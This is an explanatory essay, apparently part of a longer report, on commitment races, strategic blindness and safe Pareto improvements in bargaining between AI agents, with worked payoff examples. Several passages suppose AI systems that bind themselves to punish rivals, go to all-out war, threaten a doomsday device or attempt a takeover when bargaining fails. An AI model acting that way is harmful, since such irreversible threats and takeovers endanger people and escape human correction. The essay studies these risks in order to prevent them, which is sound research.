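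Suppose B believes that a share *r* of rivals claim 60 and the rest claim 50. If B doesn't look, claiming 50 gets it 50 × (1 − *r*) on average, while claiming 40 always gets it 40. B therefore does better to claim 40 if it believes that more than 20% of rivals claim 60. This threshold falls to 10% if the greedy rivals claim 55, and rises to 98% if they claim 99. Moderately greedy rivals would therefore find it much easier than extremely greedy ones to get B to lower its claim without looking.

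This leak is weaker than the one from looking at A directly, because a single rival can hardly change B's estimate of what rivals in general do. But if many rivals reason alike, they may all claim 60 because each expects B to have predicted that the others will. B can protect itself by using general theory only to choose a rule for bargaining, not to adjust its claim. Kokotajlo presumably intended this, but it requires B to choose a good rule while ignoring part of what it knows about the agents it will bargain with.

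#### Accidental discoveries

Kokotajlo described how an agent might learn too much by accident. Another reader had suggested that agents could avoid foolish commitments by attaching conditions to them, such as "unless I meet an agent of type X". Kokotajlo replied that working out the right exceptions could take a very long time. Along the way, the agent might realize that a certain type of agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. If it is inclined to give in, it will write an exception for that type. Planning exceptions is the sort of theorizing the agent is supposed to do during the postponement.

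Even a small risk of accidentally learning a rival's commitment adds up. If each stretch of reasoning has a 1% chance of revealing one, the agent has about a 63% chance of learning one within 100 stretches. The agent cannot then unlearn it, so it needs a rule for how to respond to a commitment it was not supposed to learn about. Any rule that stops it from giving in is already a commitment about how to bargain.

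#### Knowing what to avoid

To avoid thinking about adversaries, B has to tell them apart from other agents, which takes some thought about what they would do. B could have a separate process screen its reasoning and block thoughts about greedy rivals. But if the process blocks only those thoughts, B can infer from a block that the rival is greedy. The screen works only if it blocks thoughts about all rivals or blocks them at random, so that a block tells B nothing.

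One writer, who proposed in 2025 that agents commit before simulating, made a similar concession. He had thought that agents could easily refuse to simulate each other, because each is the product of a complicated history, such as evolution, that would be hard to simulate. He came to think that avoiding an accurate picture of what another agent would do might be quite tricky, and although he still expected agents to manage it, he was no longer very certain. The argument from complicated histories is also weaker for AI systems that run on the same model or whose code rivals can read.

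Some agents may not be able to choose what they think about. In 2009, Dai described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players with similar decision procedures move one after the other. Under his theory, the later player decides as if it had not seen the earlier move, so its choice remains linked to the other player's and both can cooperate. But if the later player has enough computing power to simulate the earlier one exactly, its reasoning establishes what the earlier player does. Its choice is then no longer linked to the earlier player's, so it defects. The earlier player expects this and defects too. With the payoffs used earlier, both get 1 instead of 3.

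Dai observed that the later player might do better if its reasoning were less accurate. But in his theory, the agent chose only its actions, while a black box did its mathematical reasoning and determined whether to run the simulation. Another participant objected that exact simulation is a crude method, since one can prove general facts about a program without running it, and asked why a player would provoke mutual defection. Dai answered that, in his formulation, the player had no choice. An agent can postpone certain thoughts only if its design lets it control its own reasoning.

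#### Rivals that don't wait

Postponement also takes time that rivals may not allow. A reader of Kokotajlo's post imagined an AI that is buying a used car and calls off the deal if the other side spends more than ten computing cycles thinking about it. The other side can then act only on decisions it has already worked out. The reader also imagined a distant agent that simulates us for 100 cycles and then stops, so it never finds out if we correct a mistake on the 101st.

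The reader nevertheless suspected that a sufficiently advanced agent would find the right commitments if it became much wiser before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo thought this was plausibly a good rule, but he saw no guarantee that every AI would follow it. He also argued that thinking about acausal trade is, in a sense, already taking part in it. If so, an agent cannot finish its theorizing before entering the interaction, because other agents may be responding to the theorizing.

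Someone also has to decide early to postpone thinking about rivals. An AI system that is very good at other problems may never have considered commitment races, and its developers may have fixed some of its bargaining behavior before it could consider them. Postponing therefore leaves part of the problem to whoever decides what the agent does in the meantime.

#### Trade with strangers

The reader who proposed the blindfold also observed that an acausal game takes place only if both agents expect, on their prior beliefs, to gain from it. This protects an agent from extortion, but it means that agents who refuse to simulate each other may miss beneficial trades.

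Suppose A and B can each give up 1 unit so that the other gets 3. If both do so, each gains 2. Each is willing only if it is confident enough that the other will do its part. If both start out that confident, they can trade without simulating each other. Otherwise, they have to think about each other to find out whether each will cooperate, and an agent that fears losing bargaining power by thinking about the other will do it only if the expected gain is large enough.

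For example, let *t* be B's probability that A is a trader, and suppose that otherwise A has made a threat that would lead B to give up 10 units if B thought about A. B does better to think about A only if

$$2t>10(1-t)$$

which means that *t* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. If giving in would reduce B's payoff by only 2 units, *t* would have to be above 50%. B would like to think about traders and ignore extortionists, but before it has thought about A, it cannot tell which A is.

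### When both sides decide to think less

The idea of gaining an advantage by thinking less came up long before Kokotajlo's post. In a 2009 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, considered an agent that moves logically second because it has the computing power to predict its rival. In Chicken, such an agent swerves when it predicts that its rival will throw out the steering wheel, so the rival wins. He argued that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always choose to use less.

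Dai replied that an agent following Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory cannot always do this. Such an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so its decision to think less may be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same. Its opponents might also distrust it. But an agent that really has little computing power, and whose opponent knows this, seems to get the advantage of moving first. Dai called this pattern "stupid winners" and asked why it would be a reasonable outcome.

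The correlation matters a great deal in Chicken. Suppose an agent that stops thinking early goes straight, and one that keeps thinking ends up swerving. Let *s* be the probability that the rival makes the same choice about thinking as we do. The average payoffs are

$$\text{stop early: } -10s+(1-s)=1-11s \qquad \text{keep thinking: } 0\cdot s-(1-s)=s-1$$

Stopping early is better only if *s* is below 1/6. Two agents that are even moderately alike should therefore both keep thinking, if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores this evidence. Kokotajlo made a related point about blindfolds, that two drivers can crash because they don't believe they are strongly correlated, or because they use causal decision theory even though they do believe it.

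Correlation between agents is an argument against racing to make a greedy commitment, but not against making a modest claim while refusing to simulate the other agent. If two similar agents both refuse to simulate each other and both claim 50, each gets 50, and this is safer the more alike they are. However, if they could have traded, their correlated refusals make both miss the gains from trade.

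Yudkowsky was not persuaded that thinking less gives an agent the first move. He thought that who moves first depends on the logical structure of the situation, which an agent can work out with very little computation in simple cases. He found it odd to imagine agents competing to be stupider, and thought Dai had not shown that stupid agents win. His objection is strongest when both agents can easily analyze the whole game, and applies less to agents whose behavior can only be found by running them for a long time.

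Nobody in the discussion could say how to measure the correlation. Dai noted that there was no known way to calculate it except in simple cases, such as when two agents are identical or easy to prove equivalent. Years later, he came across his remark again and suggested under Kokotajlo's post that it might offer a way out of the race to think as little as possible. But he thought it would be very difficult to decide on this basis how long to let an AI think before it commits. In the example above, mistaking an *s* of 10% for 30% is enough to reverse the decision, and two agents that estimate *s* differently are less alike than either may suppose.

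### Committing to a fair split before simulating

In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a more definite procedure. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than people. The post assumed that A can influence B acausally only once B deliberately simulates A and sees its commitment. It therefore proposed that each side commit before simulating the other, and demand no more than a fair share. In the demand game, both sides would commit to 50 before simulating each other.

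An agent might prefer to become what the author called a rock with an ultimatum, which can only repeat its demand. The author answered that other agents will not know about the rock until they have become rocks themselves. Each agent therefore has to choose an ultimatum compatible with the others', and an equal split is the obvious one. This answer relies on the same focal point as the game models of visible blindness, so two agents with different ideas of a fair share could still clash.

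On April 13, a day after publishing the post, the author added that the proposal depended on both parties being able to think clearly about what commitment to make and to finalize it. On April 16 he reported a potentially fatal flaw in it.

The flaw concerns an exception B could add to its commitment. B would still demand 50, but it would yield to any rival that became a rock before realizing B would make this exception. Suppose one rival in ten has claimed 80 without considering B, and the others will claim 50. Without the exception, B averages 45. With it, B also collects 20 from the rocks and averages 47. The exception does not seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes every rival it influenced.

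If every agent reasons this way, a rival that commits to 80 in ignorance gets 80. Becoming a rock is then the winning strategy for an agent that does not know this, and the commitment race may return. The procedure was meant to make hasty commitment pointless, but it would reward agents that commit before they have thought about anyone.

The exception also requires B to find out why its rival claims 80. A calculating rival that hopes to benefit from the exception will make the same claim as an ignorant one. If B cannot tell them apart and yields to both, responsive rivals will claim 80 and B will be left with 20. To tell them apart, B has to examine how the rival came to make its commitment, which may mean reconstructing much more of the rival's reasoning than B needs just to know the claim.

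Another participant in the discussion argued that B should direct its refusal at the earlier decision to become a rock. If many rocks were once unfair decision-makers and have hidden their origins, other agents will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them. Hiding then stops working, and fewer agents will choose to become rocks. This helps only if those agents anticipate the refusal. The post's author at first thought B could not influence an agent too simple to simulate B. He later accepted that even a complex agent's decisions may rest on simpler procedures, some of which a simple agent could imagine.

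*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* had claimed that an agent could resist acausal influence simply by committing before simulating. Its author withdrew that claim after finding the flaw, but he still thought that if both sides do race and their demands overlap slightly, his solution could stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. For example, if A claims 55 of 100 units and B has committed to 50, B can accept the remaining 45 with a probability slightly below 10/11. A then averages just under 50, so it gains nothing by claiming the extra 5 units, and B averages about 41 instead of getting nothing. This works only if B looks at A's claim after committing, because if B stayed blind, both would get nothing.

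## What strategic blindness costs in bargaining

Whether blindness benefits B depends on how common stubborn rivals are, how much they claim, and how reliably responsive rivals find out that B is blind.

### The break-even point

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates of how common stubborn rivals are. Suppose that a share *q* of rivals is stubborn and claims 60. With the payoffs from the first section's comparison, a blind B that claims 50 averages 50(1 − *q*), and a yielding B averages 40*q* + (1 − *q*). Blindness is better if

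$$50(1-q)>40q+(1-q)$$

which means that *q* must be below 49/89, or about 55%. If a fifth of rivals are stubborn, the blind B averages 40 and the yielding B 8.8. If four fifths are, the blind B averages 10 and the yielding B 32.2. (A selective policy that accepts a claim of 60 four times in five would average 50 − 18*q*, which beats blindness whenever there are any stubborn rivals.)

Now let stubborn rivals claim *s*, where *s* is more than 50, and let *v* be the probability that a responsive rival learns of B's blindness before it commits. A responsive rival that does not learn of it expects B to yield and claims 99, so the blind B gets nothing. Blindness is then better if

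$$q<\frac{50v-1}{50v-1+100-s}$$

The table shows the largest share of stubborn rivals at which blindness still pays.

| Stubborn claim | All responsive rivals know | 75% know | 50% know | 25% know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 52% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 60 | 55% | 48% | 38% | 22% |
| 80 | 71% | 65% | 55% | 37% |
| 99 | 98% | 97% | 96% | 92% |

The threshold falls as fewer responsive rivals know about the blindness, though only slightly when stubborn rivals claim 99. If 2% or fewer know, blindness is never advantageous.

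These figures assume that B claims 50, but a blind B can claim less if it knows what rivals in general do. If every stubborn rival claims 60, a visibly blind B can claim 40 and get it from everyone, since responsive rivals will take the other 60. That beats yielding unless every rival is stubborn. Blindness is therefore worse than yielding only if many rivals are stubborn and their claims vary, so that no single blind claim suits all of them. Suppose a share *q* of rivals is stubborn, and half of those claim 60 while the other half claim 80. A blind B that claims 40 averages 40 − 20*q*, and a yielding B averages 1 + 29*q*, so yielding is better once more than about 80% of rivals are stubborn.

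### When both sides are blind

If A and B are both blind, neither can adjust to the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes how two agents might get into this position. Two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. Each person values their favorite slot at 3 and the other's favorite at 1. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and without an agreement both get nothing. One possible program always insists on its owner's favorite. Another also insists, but gives way to a program that always insists.

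Suppose each owner expects the other to submit either the program that gives way or the one that always insists, and thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will be the one that gives way. Each then does best by submitting the program that always insists, because conceding earns only 1. Both programs insist, so there is no meeting. Both visibly ignore their rival's code, but the owners submitted them at the same time, so neither program could influence the other owner's choice.

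Two agents can also clash when neither is trying to get more than its fair share. Suppose A can use all 100 units but B can use at most 50, perhaps because the units are hours of computing time and B has less work to run. There are two well-known standards for a fair split:

- The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. If A gets *x* units and B gets the rest, the product is *x*(100 − *x*). It is largest when *x* is 50, so each gets 50.
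- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which dates from 1975, gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, about 67 for A and 33 for B.

B can defend the Nash solution by pointing out that it would also give each player 50 if B could use all 100 units, so B is not asking for special treatment. A can reply that this solution gives B everything it can use, but A only half. If both are blind and each insists on the standard that favors it, their claims total 117 and both get nothing. If each held the standard that favors the other, they would claim 50 and 33, which would avoid a clash but waste 17 units.

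The two standards differ most when B can use about half of the units, but even a small difference is enough to cause a clash.

| Most that B can use | Nash solution (A, B) | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (A, B) | Overlap if each insists on its preferred standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 50, 50 | 55.6, 44.4 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 80, 20 | 83.3, 16.7 | 3.3 |

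Kokotajlo used the same two standards to illustrate how a commitment race could end in disaster. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to all-out war. The two systems committed before they knew about each other, so neither was deliberately avoiding knowledge of its rival. But a blind agent runs the same risk, since it also fixes its demand without finding out what its rival considers fair.

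War is also worse than failing to reach a deal. If B lost *L* units in each clash instead of getting zero, the break-even share of stubborn rivals claiming 60 would be 49/(89 + *L*). That share falls from 55% to 26% if *L* is 100, and to 4.5% if *L* is 1,000. Several devices have been proposed to prevent such clashes or make them less harmful, but a blind agent cannot use all of them.

### Delaying the moment when commitments bind

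The Boomerang protocol makes every commitment tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent can withdraw it. Agents publish their commitments on shared infrastructure, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. Shortly before the period ends, an agent submits its final decision in scrambled form, and it reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent has no safe way to prove in advance that it will not back down. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment becomes final after the other agent's.

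Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Without the protocol, they would crash. The protocol keeps each commitment tentative for a minute and lets Bob submit the decision "if Alice does not withdraw, I withdraw." Alice keeps her commitment and Bob swerves, so she gains 10 and he loses 20.

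Alice and Bob can improve on this result with an additional rule. An agent who commits later can allow the earlier agent's commitment to depend on the later one, though the earlier agent may refuse. Bob can then offer to stop his car, publicly concede that Alice is braver and pay her 1 unit, provided that she withdraws. Alice would score 11 and Bob −1.

The protocol would also resolve the clash between the two standards of fairness. If A publishes its claim of 67 first, B can agree to reduce its claim to 33 if A's stands. If B publishes first, A can settle for 50. Timing still decides the split, so agents still race to publish, but they no longer lose everything if they commit within moments of each other.

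However, this works only if the infrastructure can establish who published first, and if committing elsewhere is harder or less credible. Otherwise, an agent could bind itself outside the system, or pay a trusted proxy to submit a decision it has already announced. Bob might also go straight despite being second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol's author thinks the biggest challenge is getting such infrastructure to adopt the rules. Agents that only predict each other have no shared infrastructure.

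A blind B benefits if it publishes first, because A can then adjust to B's claim. To be sure of avoiding a clash when it publishes second, B has to look at A's claim or tell the system to withdraw its own claim if the two conflict. With that instruction, B gives way to A's claim without seeing it, so if A expects this, it can claim 99. If B does neither, the protocol cannot prevent a clash with an A that stands firm.

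### Disclosing information only to matching programs

Agents may also fail to agree because one of them has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers to divide it, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

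Suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting costs each country 10. Country 2 wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, so it expects 70 from war if strong and 10 if weak. Country 1 can offer 70, which country 2 will always accept, or offer 10 and fight if country 2 turns out to be strong. Offering 10 is better if country 1 puts the chance that country 2 is strong below 75%. A strong country 2 then goes to war, even though both countries would prefer a division that gives 25 to country 1 and 75 to country 2.

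Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 could then attack that place, which would be too risky if it had to guess where the weak point was. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each country submit a device that reads the other's device before acting. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is committed to offering a fair division and leaving the weak point alone. If either country submits a different device, the other discloses nothing to it and punishes it as severely as possible. They proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get when the others punish it. This includes every efficient outcome.

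The result assumes that the players submit their devices independently, that the devices can read one another, and that nobody can disclose false information. The players also have to settle on the same set of matching devices. Many sets would work and some favor one player over another, so the players still face a bargaining problem in choosing one. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this setup as an ideal that current systems cannot reach.

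A blind agent gets little from this arrangement. In the model, an agent can submit a device that ignores all the others, and the others can tell that it has done so. The devices in the proof disclose nothing to such an agent and punish it. In the demand game, if B is blind, A's device could claim all 100 units and leave B with nothing.

Conditional disclosure would help most with clashes caused by hidden facts. A can work out its Kalai–Smorodinsky share only if it knows that B can use at most 50 units. B has a reason to hide this limit, since both standards give B 50 if A thinks B can use all 100. But if both already know the limit and disagree about what is fair, they have nothing to disclose.

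### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the damage of fighting without having to agree on who deserves the territory.

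*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who delegate a game to representatives. The players agree to change their representatives' instructions, for instance by ruling out some actions or assigning different values to the outcomes. They aim to guarantee that every player does at least as well as before, without estimating how the representatives will play.

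Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If one player dares and the other swerves, the darer gets 5 and the swerver gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and each loses 9. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better.

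The players agree to each write down "dare" or "swerve" privately and reveal their notes at the same time. A binding agreement then determines their actions and any payment between them. If player 1 wrote "dare" and player 2 wrote "swerve", player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays player 2 3 units, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both wrote "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every payoff in the new game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so each player has the same incentives as before. No outcome is worse for either player than the corresponding outcome in the original game, and most are better.

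| Notes | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

This assumes that players behave the same way in two games with the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the assumption formally for games without strictly dominated actions, which are always worse than some other action. The assumption is plausible for agents that only maximize expected payoff, but less so for agents that become more reckless when a crash loses them 2 instead of 9.

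The agreement also needs a source of extra value. In the example, the extra value comes from player 2 conceding, which makes 8 units available in total, compared with at most 6 otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that if players can promise only to choose certain actions and to destroy some of their own payoff, they cannot improve a two-player game in this way when it has two different efficient payoffs that players might actually reach. The demand game has one such payoff for every way of dividing the full 100 units, so these promises cannot improve it.

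An outside party can supply the missing value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement then exists essentially whenever the players' total payoff differs between outcomes. In the demand game, for example, suppose A and B agree to use all 100 units whatever they claim. Each gets nine tenths of what its claim would have earned, plus 10. A clash then gives each of them 10 instead of nothing, and an equal split gives each 55. The outside party acts as an insurer, adding 10 units when the claims add up to 100 and keeping 80 when they clash. It breaks even if one round in nine is a clash and the claims add up to 100 in the rest. The insurer has to prevent A and B from secretly agreeing on an equal split beforehand, since they would then collect its 10 units every time.

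A blind B can take part in agreements like these, because neither player sees the other's note before writing its own. But B must be in contact with A before they play and must not have already committed itself in the original game.

### Renegotiation after a blind claim

Programs that can read each other do not need a joint agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied programs that have a default, such as "always claim 67." When two such programs meet, each works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful, each proposes an alternative that is no worse for either side, and they carry it out if their proposals match. Otherwise, both follow their defaults. In the meeting example, both programs could propose the third slot, which would give each owner 1 instead of nothing.

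The programs may also disagree about which alternative to choose, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a whole set of acceptable outcomes. A fixed rule then picks an efficient outcome from those that both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. A program can offer its rival this much without encouraging it to bargain harder, because that payoff is no better for the rival than giving in completely.

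How much the guarantee is worth depends on how bad a clash is. In Chicken, with the payoffs used in the first section, no efficient outcome gives a driver less than −1, so two drivers who would otherwise crash and get −10 are sure of at least −1 each. In the ordinary demand game, the guarantee is zero for both players, the same as they get from a clash. If B can use at most 50 units, the guarantee is still zero for B but 50 for A, because no efficient split gives A less than that. So in the clash between the two standards of fairness, only A is certain to gain.

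In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives a higher-stakes example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands but agree that if bargaining fails, each will attempt a takeover without any doomsday device.

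The first system's default is blind because it demands 50% whatever the other side does, and adding renegotiation does not change that demand. A blind agent can therefore renegotiate if it fixes its claim first and then lets a program read its rival's code only to decide what happens after a clash. This protects its share even though it is no longer fully blind. An agent that won't let any of its programs read the rival's code cannot renegotiate.

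#### Whether renegotiation encourages higher claims

An agent that expects renegotiation may initially claim more because it would lose less in a clash. Suppose each side loses 100 units in a clash, and B thinks its rival will claim either 40 or 50. Claiming 50 always succeeds. Claiming 60 is better only if B thinks the chance that its rival will claim 40 is above 94%. If renegotiation reduces the loss from a clash to zero, that threshold falls to 83%.

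DiGiovanni considers two ways to rule this out. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its rival takes part. A blind agent meets this requirement if it does not know whether its rival will take part. The second requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made had it known its rival would not take part. A blind agent can violate this requirement, for example by claiming 60 because it expects most rivals to renegotiate, when it would have claimed 50 had it known its rival would not. Researchers have not settled which requirement is necessary.

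Partial blindness in a rival can also weaken the incentive to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that nobody treats an agent worse for being willing to renegotiate. But DiGiovanni notes that agents worried about exploitation might refuse to examine each other in detail and rely on coarse facts, such as whether the other side renegotiates. Such a rival might bargain harder against every agent that renegotiates. He also reports that the 2024 algorithm needs revision, because it offers the fallback to any rival with the right type of program, including one that has become more aggressive.

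#### Surrogate goals

An agent, B, can adopt a surrogate goal without looking at its rival. B builds a successor that also cares about something B has no stake in, such as keeping a worthless stone intact. The successor gives in to threats against the stone as readily as to slightly more costly threats against what B values. A rival can then threaten the stone instead, and if it carries out the threat, B loses nothing it originally cared about.

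If B never looks at threats, its successor gives in neither to threats against the surrogate goal nor to threats against B's original goals, so the two are equally effective. The rival still has to know about the surrogate goal and be willing to threaten it instead. A surrogate goal is useless in the ordinary demand game, because B loses its share of the units in a clash, and nobody can redirect that loss to something worthless.

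#### Committing too early to use these devices

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that AI systems or people might make hasty commitments that rule them out. In one of his examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either finds out that the other has. Each could instead promise to drop the demand if it discovers a conflict, but may keep the demand unconditional for fear that its rival would exploit the promise by demanding more.

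An agent that becomes blind to protect its share is also tempted to commit unconditionally. A commitment to "claim 50 no matter what" deters a responsive rival, but if it has no exception for renegotiation, the agent may be unable to add one later. An exception that changes only what happens after a clash, not the claim itself, gives a rival much less to exploit than a promise to back down.

DiGiovanni's agenda incorporated feedback from a February workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*. In the agenda, DiGiovanni proposes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run these tests. DiGiovanni also reports in the agenda, based on anecdotal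 evidence, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given substantial context.

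## Updateless policies that look and then decide whether to yield

A selective policy, a rule fixed in advance for when to yield, can protect B's share as well as blindness does and still let B get some of what a stubborn rival leaves. But A must be able to check the rule, and B must choose it using whatever beliefs it has at the time.

### Choosing a whole rule at once

In most theories of rational choice, an agent updates on what it observes and then chooses, as B does when it yields. An updateless agent instead uses its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything, to rank complete rules for what to do after each possible observation. It then follows the best rule whatever it observes. Updateless decision theory (UDT) applies this standard to every choice.

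Let *π* be a rule for B, and let *π(a | c)* be the probability that B takes action *a* after seeing that A has committed to *c*. Write *P(c; π)* for B's prior probability that A commits to *c* if B follows *π*, and *u(a, c)* for what B then earns. The value of the rule is

$$U(\pi)=\sum_{c}P(c;\pi)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid c)\,u(a,c)$$

An updateless B picks the rule with the highest *U*, whereas a yielding B maximizes *u(a, c)* separately for each *c* it sees and so ignores how its rule affects which commitment A makes.

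*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates the difference with a version of Chicken. A predictor dares or swerves, and Alice sees its move before making her own. The predictor foresees Alice's rule perfectly and does what is best for itself. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. If her rule is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1, but if her rule is to dare regardless, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore adopts the second rule, even though swerving would be better if she did face a daring predictor.

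An updateless agent sometimes yields. Suppose a predictor has probability *p* of being what Macé and colleagues call crazy, meaning it dares whatever Alice's rule is. Always daring then earns her −10*p* on average, and swerving when the predictor dares earns her −1. An updateless Alice therefore yields if *p* is above 1/10. She does so because her prior probability of facing a crazy predictor is high enough, not because she has just seen a predictor dare.

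### Blindness as a restricted rule

A blind B also follows a rule, but one in which the action doesn't depend on the observation, so that *π(a | c)* is the same for every *c*. These constant rules are a subset of all rules, and therefore

$$\max_{\text{all rules}}U(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\text{constant rules}}U(\pi)$$

By B's prior, the best rule that uses the information is at least as good as the best rule that ignores it. The reasoning resembles Good's proof, but it also holds against a responsive rival, because an updateless agent best-responds to what it sees only if its rule requires it to.

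Yudkowsky has objected for this reason to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent that learns something just reacts as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless a rival would accept a loss to punish it specifically for having learned something.

The inequality assumes that A responds to B's rule and not to whether B has looked. A might instead treat looking as a sign that B will yield, and may lose nothing by doing so. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that bargain by submitting programs. Bob can first visit a trusted server to see what Alice's program demands. Alice has a reason to add a clause that demands more if he visited, because he probably looked in order to adapt. If Bob looked, he would then face the higher demand even if he follows a firm rule. DiGiovanni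 notes that Alice would do better to test directly whether Bob's choice depends on her demands, if she can. When rivals can tell only whether B has looked, not looking still has an advantage.

A can often verify that B is blind to its claims more easily than it can verify B's rule for responding to them. A can see from the street that B has no mailbox, but a rule such as "accept 60 five times in six" describes what B would do in cases that may never arise. A can learn almost nothing about how often B refuses from one refusal. If A and B are programs that read each other's code, the rule may be as easy to verify as blindness, because A can run B's program on any claim.

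The more rivals are stubborn, the fewer responsive rivals need to believe B's rule for looking to beat staying blind. Suppose a fifth of rivals stubbornly claim 60, and every responsive rival knows when B is blind, so that a blind B claiming 50 averages 40. If B instead looks, it accepts a claim of 60 five times in six and a claim of 99 half the time. Responsive rivals that believe this claim 50, while the rest assume B will yield and claim 99. B then averages more than 40 only if about 83% or more of the responsive rivals believe the rule. If half of all rivals are stubborn, a blind B averages 25, and looking does better once about a third of the responsive rivals believe the rule.

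#### Following the rule when it hurts

Once A has irrevocably claimed 60, B could have 40 for certain, but following the rule means risking getting nothing. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a more drastic case, in which two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out threats, even when doing so is ruinous, and so has enslaved the other. Both are transparent, meaning that neither can deceive the other about their dispositions. The slave can end the slavery by becoming someone who ignores threats, since threatening such a person would be pointless.

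In Parfit's story the slave does this, and then the bomber absent-mindedly repeats the old threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses and both die. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in that moment. A defender of updateless choice would reply that the refusal is part of the rule that ended the slavery, so the two cannot be judged separately.

Against a responsive rival, B's payoff depends on whether B will in fact refuse and whether A can tell, not on who is right about the word "rational". But Parfit's view affects credibility, because an agent that shares it will be tempted to abandon the rule as soon as following it would leave the agent worse off, and a rival that knows this will not expect the agent to follow it.

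### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

In reply to Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky gave a rule for responding to unfair demands. He imagined dividing $10 with someone who insists on $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than the $5 they would have received by asking for a fair split. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the probability of agreement depends on the size of the demand and not on when it was made.

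In the demand game, B accepts any claim *s* above 50 with a probability slightly below 50/*s*. A then averages just under 50 from any such claim, and B's average share shrinks quickly as the claim grows.

| A's claim | How often B accepts (just under) | B's average if A is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 91% | 40.9 |
| 60 | 83% | 33.3 |
| 80 | 63% | 12.5 |
| 99 | 51% | 0.5 |

Suppose again that a share *q* of rivals stubbornly claim 60, and that responsive rivals know B's approach. With this rule, B averages about

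$$50(1-q)+33.3q=50-16.7q$$

This is more than a blind claim of 50 earns if any rivals are stubborn, and more than yielding earns if *q* is below about 0.88.

| Share of stubborn rivals | Yield | Claim 50 blind | Claim 40 blind | Accept 60 five times in six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 40 | 40 | 46.7 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 25 | 40 | 41.7 |
| 80% | 32.2 | 10 | 40 | 36.7 |
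| 90% | 36.1 | 5 | 40 | 35 |

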